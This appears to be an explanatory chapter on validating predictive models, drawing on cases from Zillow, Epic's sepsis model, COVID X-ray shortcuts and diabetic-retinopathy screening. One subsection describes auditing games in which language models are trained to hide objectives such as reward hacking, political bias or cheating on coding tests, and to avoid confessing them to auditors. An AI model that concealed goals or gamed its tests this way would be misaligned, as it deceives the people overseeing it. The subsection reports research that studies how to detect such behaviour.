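Counting breaches also ignores their timing and size. Four breaches scattered over a year give the same count as four in one week, and a loss that exceeds the limit by $1,000 counts the same as one that exceeds it by $10 million. A validator should look at the dates and sizes, and report how likely the test was to miss a fault large enough to matter. Without that figure, a manager could easily take a pass as much stronger evidence than it is.

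### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow Group, which runs US property websites, introduced the Zestimate in 2006, an automated estimate of a home's value that anyone can look up for free. In 2018 the company started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. In February 2021 it announced that the Zestimate would be the initial cash offer on eligible homes in more than 20 cities (Zillow, 2021).

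Zillow was using an existing model for a new purpose, so it needed new evidence. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider extra analysis when they extend a model beyond its original purpose, though this guidance didn't apply to Zillow. The median error of 1.9% in the announcement was for homes already on the market. In Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report, the median error was 2.65% for listed homes and 7.26% for unlisted homes. The programme's appeal was that owners could sell without listing, so the larger figure was probably the better guide to the new use.

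Both figures describe estimates of a home's value, but a company that buys homes to resell needs to know what they will sell for later. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the programme depended on forecasting prices accurately "three to six months in the future", as Fortune (2021) reported. The programme had little room for error. Zillow Group (2021) told investors on a November 2021 earnings call that its target had been to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even.

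Errors on individual homes partly cancel out over thousands of purchases, but a mistake about the whole market affects every home at once, as a recession affects every borrower. A company can lose money even when prices rise. Suppose it pays $400,000 for a house and expects to spend $24,000 on repairs, interest and selling costs. It breaks even if prices rise by 6% before the sale, but if they rise by only 2%, it loses $16,000, or 4% of what it paid.

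In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and forecast up to $265 million of further losses. The programme had made 5.76% on the homes it sold in the second quarter, before some costs, and the company expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. The fourth-quarter losses on homes were lower than forecast, but Zillow Group reported that its Homes division lost $881 million before tax over the year, which includes running costs as well as pricing mistakes.

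People disagree about the cause. On the earnings call, the finance chief, Allen Parker, said the company's forecasts had lagged behind rapidly rising prices when it decided to buy more homes, and that price growth then slowed sharply. Analysts cited by Fortune (2022) blamed an algorithm that struggled in an overheated market. The magazine gave the example of a house near Cincinnati that Zillow bought for $350,000 and sold three months later for $329,000.

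Investors who sued the company put more of the blame on its managers. They allege that Zillow, trying to catch up with competitors, launched "Project Ketchup", in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. They also allege that the company cut contractors' pay and work, so many contractors turned down jobs and unsold homes piled up. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington repeated these allegations as background when it allowed the investors to sue as a group.

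Zillow Group explains the adjustments differently in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review that decision. The company says it made them to avoid offering sellers too little while prices were rising fast, and that they overshot when the market cooled. Both sides accept that the company adjusted its prices but disagree about why and about whether it misled investors. Zillow was still pursuing its petition in September 2026, according to Mealey's *Zillow Asks High Court To Clarify Inflation Maintenance Certification Standard* (2026).

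Each explanation calls for a different test. If the forecasts were at fault, Zillow needed to back-test them three to six months ahead and stress-test them against a sudden slowdown in price growth. If the adjustments were at fault, it needed to compare results with and without them. If the backlog caused much of the damage, the weak assumption it needed to test was how long each home would take to sell. Zillow blamed some of its delayed sales on a shortage of renovation and resale capacity.

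Barton said the company had tested with historical data and a great many simulations before starting, but it then met larger price swings than its models had treated as possible. The programme ran for about three and a half years, long enough for only 7 to 14 non-overlapping forecasts of three to six months. In November 2021 the company put swings of that size into its model of a larger business, rather than treating them as a freak result of the pandemic, and found a high chance that the programme would at some point endanger the whole company.

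## Can explanation tools show that a model works for the right reasons?

The lender's model could be a boosted-tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A validator can read one tree but can't keep several hundred in mind. For these models and for neural networks, validators therefore use explanation tools, which probe a finished model and summarise how its outputs depend on its inputs. But a tool may describe the model wrongly, or the person reading a correct description may not notice that the model's reasons are bad.

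### Plotting one input at a time

Partial dependence shows how a model's average output changes with one input. To draw the curve for monthly income, the validator sets every applicant's income to $2,000, leaves their other details alone and averages the model's estimates, then does the same at $3,000, $4,000 and so on. In symbols,

PD(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*x*, other inputs of applicant *i*)

where *f* is the model and the sum runs over *n* applicants. If the average estimated probability of default falls from 8% at $2,000 to 3% at $6,000, the model treats higher earners as safer, as the lender would expect.

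Averages can hide opposite effects. Suppose an extra existing loan raises the estimate by 2 percentage points for half the applicants and lowers it by 2 points for the other half. The curve is then flat, and the validator may conclude that existing loans don't affect the model's estimates. Drawing a separate line for each applicant would show both effects.

The calculation also includes people who are unlikely to exist, such as someone who earns $2,000 a month and pays $4,000 a month on a mortgage. The model has therefore had almost no data on such people, but its estimates for them still enter the average. Accumulated local effects, a method that Apley and Zhu published in 2020, largely avoids this problem. The validator sorts applicants into narrow bands by their real income, then moves everyone's income from the bottom of their band to the top and averages the change in the estimate within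 each band. The running total of these average changes gives the curve. If they are −0.6, −0.4 and −0.1 points in the first three bands, the curve falls to −0.6, −1.0 and −1.1.

Developers can also build a model with a monotonicity constraint, which prevents it from lowering its estimate of risk when a chosen input, such as the number of missed payments, goes up and everything else stays the same. The validator then knows the direction of that input's effect for every applicant. But a constraint can also hide evidence that the model lacks an important input. In the earlier example of a linear model built without income, applicants with more loans wrongly looked safer, and the unexpected sign was a clue that something was missing. A constraint would have moved that weight from −0.6 to 0, which looks harmless, although the true effect was +1 and the model still lacked income.

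### Dividing the credit among inputs

Shapley values divide a single estimate among the inputs that produced it. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. The credit for input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is how far the estimate moves from the average when the model has only the inputs in *S*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. If the inputs are added one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly those in *S* are added before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that an input contributes when it is added.

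Suppose a model uses only missed card payments and missed loan payments. For one applicant, the estimate moves by 10 points with either input alone and 12 points with both. Missed card payments add 10 points if they are added first and 2 points (12 − 10) if they are added second, so their credit is the average, 6. Missed loan payments also get 6, and the two credits add up to 12.

Suppose that in another model each input alone moves the estimate by 6 points and both together move it by 12. The credits are again 6 and 6, so the two charts look the same. But if the developers remove missed card payments, the first model's estimate falls by only 2 points and the second's by 6. The Shapley values don't show that the inputs in the first model are near-substitutes.

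Permutation importance can mislead in the opposite direction. It measures how much a model's errors grow when someone shuffles one input's values among the applicants. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, shuffling either one may increase errors only slightly, so both can look unimportant even though the model relies heavily on the information they share.

Shapley values also depend on how the software calculates them. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets of inputs to evaluate, and credit models can have hundreds of inputs, so the software works from a sample. It also can't leave an input out, so it substitutes a random value. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, point out that one common version of SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, would replace an applicant's debt and debt-to-income ratio separately, even though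 one determines the other.

### Tests on credit models

Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford, worked with FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, to test how well such tools describe credit models. Seven companies applied their tools to the same set of models, and the research team added some open-source tools. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, all built on US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017.

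The study's section on model risk management tested whether each tool could identify the ten inputs that mattered most to a model overall. The researchers changed all ten for every applicant in the direction that should reduce risk, and measured how far the estimated probability of default fell. For comparison, they did the same with ten random inputs and with ten closely correlated with the tool's selections. Of the 16 sets of answers based on Shapley values, 14 beat these benchmarks. Other methods had mixed results, and some tools did no better than random selection. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider on complex models.

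The better tools also largely agreed once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. A validator should probably group inputs this way before concluding that two tools conflict. When companies recommended dropping the few inputs that contributed most to racial disparities, the resulting models were not much fairer and predicted noticeably worse. The near-substitutes problem may explain part of this, because the remaining inputs can carry much of the same information.

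FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) summed up the findings as "cautious optimism". That seems fair for what the researchers tested, which was whether a tool can find inputs that move a model's output. They did not know the correct answer for any model, so they could rank the tools but not say how close the best ones came to it. They also could not judge whether a model's reasons were good. The credit bureau had hidden the descriptions of some inputs, which limited how far anyone could apply knowledge of lending.

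### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a clue that goes with the right answer in its training data but has no real connection to that answer. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported models that could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way to see what those models had learned.

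The usual training data made shortcuts easy to learn. The 408 images from COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 images without the disease came from one US hospital. A model could therefore tell the two groups apart by any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

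To find out why, the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, the shoulders, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

The researchers then tested these suspicions by editing the images. They swapped the side markers between an image of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it, and the model's estimated odds of disease rose when an image received the marker more common among COVID-19 patients. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the estimated odds. These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show how the output responds when only the suspected clue changes.

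The investigation also found that patients' positions differed between the COVID-19 images and the other images in both collections. A model could use position as a shortcut and still score well on the outside images, so a test on outside data could have missed the problem. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should have to use explanation tools before a medical model reaches patients.

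A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason. Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before building a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that each look for one kind of clue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without it, the data contain that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

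### When nobody knows what to look for

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect the data before they drew any maps, but a validator often has no such reason. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation tools still help in that situation.

Researchers added false clues to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The clues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For example, they put the hospital tag on the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, and a model trained on these images learned to rely on the tag. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the clue to other images switched the model's answer to the class paired with that clue more than 85% of the time. For sound models, the figure was below 10%.

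When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, saliency maps usually highlighted it. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag for sound models that ignored it, which would be a false alarm. None of the mapping methods worked well for the blurred background. On images without the tag, the maps gave no reliable sign that the model was faulty.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. Among people not warned about false clues, the median rating for faulty models was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds. The explanations raised some doubt, but people still did not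 reject the faulty models, and one kind lowered the rating of sound models by just as much. Among those warned, only people using a method that tests a model's response to a named concept, such as stripes, rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2.

Later studies are more mixed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some explanations may detect unknown clues after all, and proposed a way to compare different kinds of tool on that task. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five false clues in sound recordings, and models learned four of them as shortcuts. An automated search for sounds that recurred in the explanations described three of the four clearly, but described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. The search raised no false alarms on models that had not learned a shortcut,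 though five clues are too few to estimate how often it would.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting image models when data were scarce and a false clue was very strongly correlated with the right answer. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that didn't. But many of the methods needed someone to label which images contained the clue. An automated tool for this, which groups saliency maps, worked poorly when the image features were complex or when very few images broke the usual link between the clue and the answer. The study therefore gives better evidence that explanations can help correct a model's reliance on a known false clue than that they can help find an unknown one.

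Part of the difficulty may be how people use the tools. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that most analyses examine images one at a time, with no statistical test across the whole data set. A reviewer who looks at twenty maps can easily see a pattern that isn't there. Technical scores may not help reviewers much in choosing a tool. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that no measure of how faithfully a tool describes a model appeared to predict whether the tool would be useful to people.

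The lender can test its own review the way Adebayo and colleagues tested theirs. An employee could train a copy of the model on records in which a meaningless branch code almost always matches the outcome, then give the copy to a validator who doesn't know about the code. If the validator approves it, the lender shouldn't rely much on that validator's approval of the real model.

### Searching a language model for a planted objective

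AI developers have used the same idea to test whether auditors can find hidden problems in language models. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a problem and conceal it. Other teams then try to find the problem without being told what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high scores in training. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

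This is a better result than Adebayo and colleagues' participants achieved, but four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and people can't play again once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the game to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings and for searching its training data were key to winning. However, the researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so the rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

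Sheshadri and colleagues created a much larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught some models the behaviour through example conversations and others through invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

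With ordinary conversation alone, the agent included the right answer among its guesses in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for a text and collected the target model's continuations, without looking inside the target model. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal workings helped with the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had received the stronger training against confession, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average. On the hardest group, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

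Sometimes a tool found good evidence but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. A tool revealed internal activity related to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now dated model, so stronger agents may miss such evidence less often.

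Two features of the test probably make auditing look easier than it is. The agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas a real auditor would have to investigate each one. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would report a problem in a sound model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than problems that arise on their own.

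### Explain a complex model or build a simpler one?

One response to these results is to require models that people can understand without a separate tool. A short decision tree is one example. Another is a generalised additive model, which for the lender might take the form

log-odds of default = *b* + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt) + *f*₃(missed payments)

The whole model consists of the constant *b* and the functions *f*, each of which the validator can plot as a curve. Income has the same effect on everyone's log-odds, so the income curve shows that effect itself, whereas a partial dependence plot shows an average over applicants.

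The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models like these, because an explanation produced afterwards can be unfaithful to the model it describes. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) list further weaknesses in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements. A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and there is no agreed way to check that an explanation is correct. A developer can also manipulate a model so that its explanations mislead, which is a particular problem for an independent validator.

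The argument for accepting explanation tools is that a reviewer needs evidence on particular questions, not a complete account of the model. A map that leads someone to swap the markers on an X-ray is useful even if it is wrong about other things. Simple models also have limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so an additive model with 300 curves may be readable only in principle. A readable formula also doesn't guarantee a sensible target, since an additive model could have predicted health costs instead of illness, just as a complex one did.

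Much of the disagreement is about how much less accurate a simpler model would be. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect complex models to predict better in some uses, but note that Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, in a joint report, doubt that they always do. The difference in accuracy probably depends on the kind of data. If a logistic regression nearly matches the lender's complex model, as in the earlier benchmarking example, the small gain in accuracy hardly justifies using a model that nobody can fully check. For X-rays, where a single pixel means nothing alone, a readable model of comparable accuracy may not exist.

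Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise for supervisors. Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing the two under very different conditions. Supervisors could then accept a model that falls somewhat short of their standards for explanation if it performs clearly and significantly better. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, keep people involved and install "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. For models that help set a bank's required capital, supervisors could restrict complex ones to certain kinds of lending. They could also set a stricter minimum for the calculated requirement, to limit how far a model that nobody can fully explain could lower it.

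## Will a model that worked where it was built work where it is used?

A validator can understand a model completely and still not know whether it will work somewhere new. If the lender switched to a readable model, it would still have no evidence about the farmers at its new branches, because none of its records come from farmers. It has to test the model on those farmers. Validators usually do this in stages, each closer to real use than the one before.

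### From held-out data to a field trial

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes internal from external validation. Internal validation tests a model on data from the same population as the data used to build it. Testing on the lender's 1,000 held-out loans is one example. Another is cross-validation, in which developers might split their data into ten parts and use each part to test a model built from the other nine. These tests can detect overfitting, but the same people, equipment and working habits are behind both the test data and the data used to build the model.

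External validation tests a model on new people, either from the same place at a later time (temporal validation) or from somewhere else (geographic validation). Both can use existing records, so they are fairly cheap and put nobody at risk. But records can make a model look easier to run than it is. A hospital's database may show that a blood test was taken at 9:00 without making it obvious that the result arrived at 10:30, too late for a 10:00 prediction.

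A silent trial, or silent running, exposes problems like this. The model runs on live data alongside current practice, but staff don't see its outputs. The validator can check that the data arrive in time, count how many alerts staff would have to answer, and later compare the scores with what happened. Because nobody acts on the scores, they can't change the outcomes, but the trial also can't show whether staff would respond sensibly to the alerts or ignore them.

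To find out whether a model works where it is used, researchers need a monitored field trial. Staff use the model while researchers watch for harm and keep a safeguard in place, such as a specialist who checks every result. To learn whether the model also helps, researchers need a comparison group that goes without it.

### How data shift between places

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. *X* denotes the model's inputs for a person, and *Y* denotes the outcome. Three simple types of shift differ in what changes and what stays the same.

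| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(*X*) | The risk for given inputs, P(*Y* given *X*) | A hospital treats older patients |
| Prevalence shift | How common the outcome is, P(*Y*) | What people with and without the outcome look like, P(*X* given *Y*) | A clinic screens the public instead of referred patients |
| Concept shift | The risk for given inputs, P(*Y* given *X*) | Possibly the mix of inputs | A new treatment makes an operation safer |

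Covariate shift can lower a model's AUC even if every probability it predicts is still correct. If the patients at a new hospital are all about the same age and equally ill, their true risks are close together and no model can rank them well. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike.

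As the lender's figures showed, a change in prevalence alters a model's positive predictive value even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the positive predictive value is about 67% when 20% of people have the disease but only 14% when 2% do. To return to 67% at the lower prevalence without losing sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

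The probabilities also need correcting. If the shift really is only in prevalence, a validator can multiply each person's odds by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

where π₁ is the old prevalence and π₂ the new one. For someone to whom the model gave a 50% probability when prevalence was 20%, the odds fall from 1 to about 0.08 when prevalence is 2%, which is a probability of about 8%.

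No such formula can fix a concept shift, because the old data contain no information about the new relationship. Concept shift often comes mixed with other shifts. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, 4.1% of patients died at the start and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. The average prediction rose because the mix of patients had changed, with later patients being older, for example, while better care probably made surgery safer for any given patient. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37, yet the AUC showed no steady decline.

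A model can appear to detect differences between patients when it is picking up differences in how they were measured. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other respects, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on hospital details such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, so the model would be of little use in a hospital with one scanner.

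### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

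Even some of the correct alerts would have added little, because doctors had already started treatment. The model correctly flagged only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined its target. The company identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases doctors recognised, at about the time they recognised them. Scores can also reflect treatment that has already begun. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals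 or patients. The lower figure at Michigan therefore partly reflects a weak choice of target, rather than only a difference in patients.

Researchers later compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, so it may have been least useful at some of the hospitals that most needed it. Very ill patients often have abnormal readings even without sepsis, which may make sepsis harder to detect.

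*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined these nine sets of results with two other studies and got a pooled AUC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means chance explains almost none of the variation between results. But with more than 900,000 patients, even small differences can produce a high index, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

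### The revised, locally trained version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a boosted-tree model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients, and it uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own records before switching it on. Each system kept the old version running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at all four systems, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old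 one.

To compare the four systems, Wong and colleagues found the score at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

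A hospital whose patients score like Michigan's would miss many more cases if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. The table also shows that a calculation from prevalence alone can be wrong. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan. If nothing else had differed, MetroHealth's positive predictive value would have been about 6%. It was 20% because the model's specificity was much higher there.

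The mix of patients probably explains much of this. The study included people who visited the emergency department and went home, and half of MetroHealth's encounters lasted less than about five hours. A model can fairly easily give a lower score to someone with a sprained ankle than to someone with sepsis. The other health system to publish a large test, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, reported results separately for different kinds of patient. The model's overall AUC there was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The second figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

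*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham ran its locally trained model silently for more than five months in 2024 before deciding whether to use it. The health system had trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, so the silent run was also a temporal validation. At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases and false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. It flagged about 42,000 of 198,494 encounters, and about 11% of those flagged had sepsis.

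The AUC of 0.89 was for Sepsis-3, the definition used in training. With the same scores and patients, it was 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports and 0.85 under one used for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. Some of the difference between published AUCs for sepsis models may therefore come from different definitions, and a hospital should test with the definition that fits its purpose.

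Whether a model is evaluated by patient or by prediction can matter even more. Most studies compare the highest score from each stay between patients who developed sepsis and those who didn't, but staff have to respond to a stream of scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the revised model both ways on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, where it was running silently without local training. The AUC was 0.86 by patient, but 0.62 when the test was whether, hour by hour, recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. There were about 6 false alerts for each true one by the first method and 24 by the second. In a simulation that muted repeat alerts for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, perhaps because early false alarms muted later, useful ones.

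The hourly figure may slightly understate the model's performance. It compares patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so it doesn't count the benefit of higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis occurs. In the locally tuned systems, the AUC for predictions up to four hours ahead was 0.75 to 0.86. The studies used different methods and different versions of the model, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from local training.

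Wong and colleagues found another condition that a hospital could easily overlook. Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores for patients who don't yet have a complete blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had already begun by then, and the researchers had to leave them out. The model might perform worse at a hospital with a slow laboratory than its published AUC would lead the hospital to expect.

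None of this shows that patients do better. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study that suggested Epic's model might improve outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the odds even if the alerts saved no one. The revised model appears to rank patients much better than the original but still produce a great many false alarms.

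### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists (*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, MIT Technology Review, 2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and results could take ten weeks. Google had developed a model that could in principle grade an image within ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

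Researchers had already compared the model with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. This external validation used the right population, but only images clear enough to grade. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

A rejected image meant that the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, 100 of them have the disease, and the system rejects the images of a fifth of those with the disease and a fifth of those without it. If its sensitivity is 90%, it detects 72 of the 100 people with the disease, because that figure excludes rejected images. Another 20 depend on a second visit for a diagnosis, and 180 healthy people have to make the same trip.

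Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The system sent images over the internet for analysis, and slow connections at several clinics held up the queue. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. When the system worked, it could be a great help. Another nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

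In response, the team improved the screening procedure without needing to change the model. Eye specialists began reviewing rejected images together with the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring everyone whose image the system couldn't grade. Beede (2020) says in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that this helped avoid unnecessary travel and missed work.

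*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective study of the system's accuracy that ran alongside the fieldwork. At nine primary care sites, the system graded images while patients were there, and regional retina specialists checked every image for safety. Among 7,651 patients, the system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and its specificity was 95.4%, about the same as theirs.

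So the model worked in Thai clinics when nurses could photograph both of a patient's eyes. The study excluded other patients, and few clinics could have a specialist check every image in routine use. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2022 commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, listed slow internet, camera trouble and the lack of shared electronic records as problems without proven solutions.

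Detection also helps only if patients then get treatment, and an accuracy test can't measure whether they do. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend their follow-up appointments.

### Is any model ever "validated"?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a prediction model "validated" or "externally valid". Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a single external study shows only how the model performed in one setting at one time.

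Their best evidence comes from a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, which let them estimate a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result at a new site would probably fall. The interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for AUC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of observed to expected deaths. A hospital adopting this model could find that about a quarter as many patients die as the model predicts, or nearly twice as many. The hospital could learn very little about which to expect from the average across the 24 groups.

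The dispute is partly about the word "validated". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that people may wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use, when many models that have gone through validation perform poorly. Naming the setting avoids this problem by giving people a claim they can check, such as "well calibrated for adults at these four hospitals in 2024".

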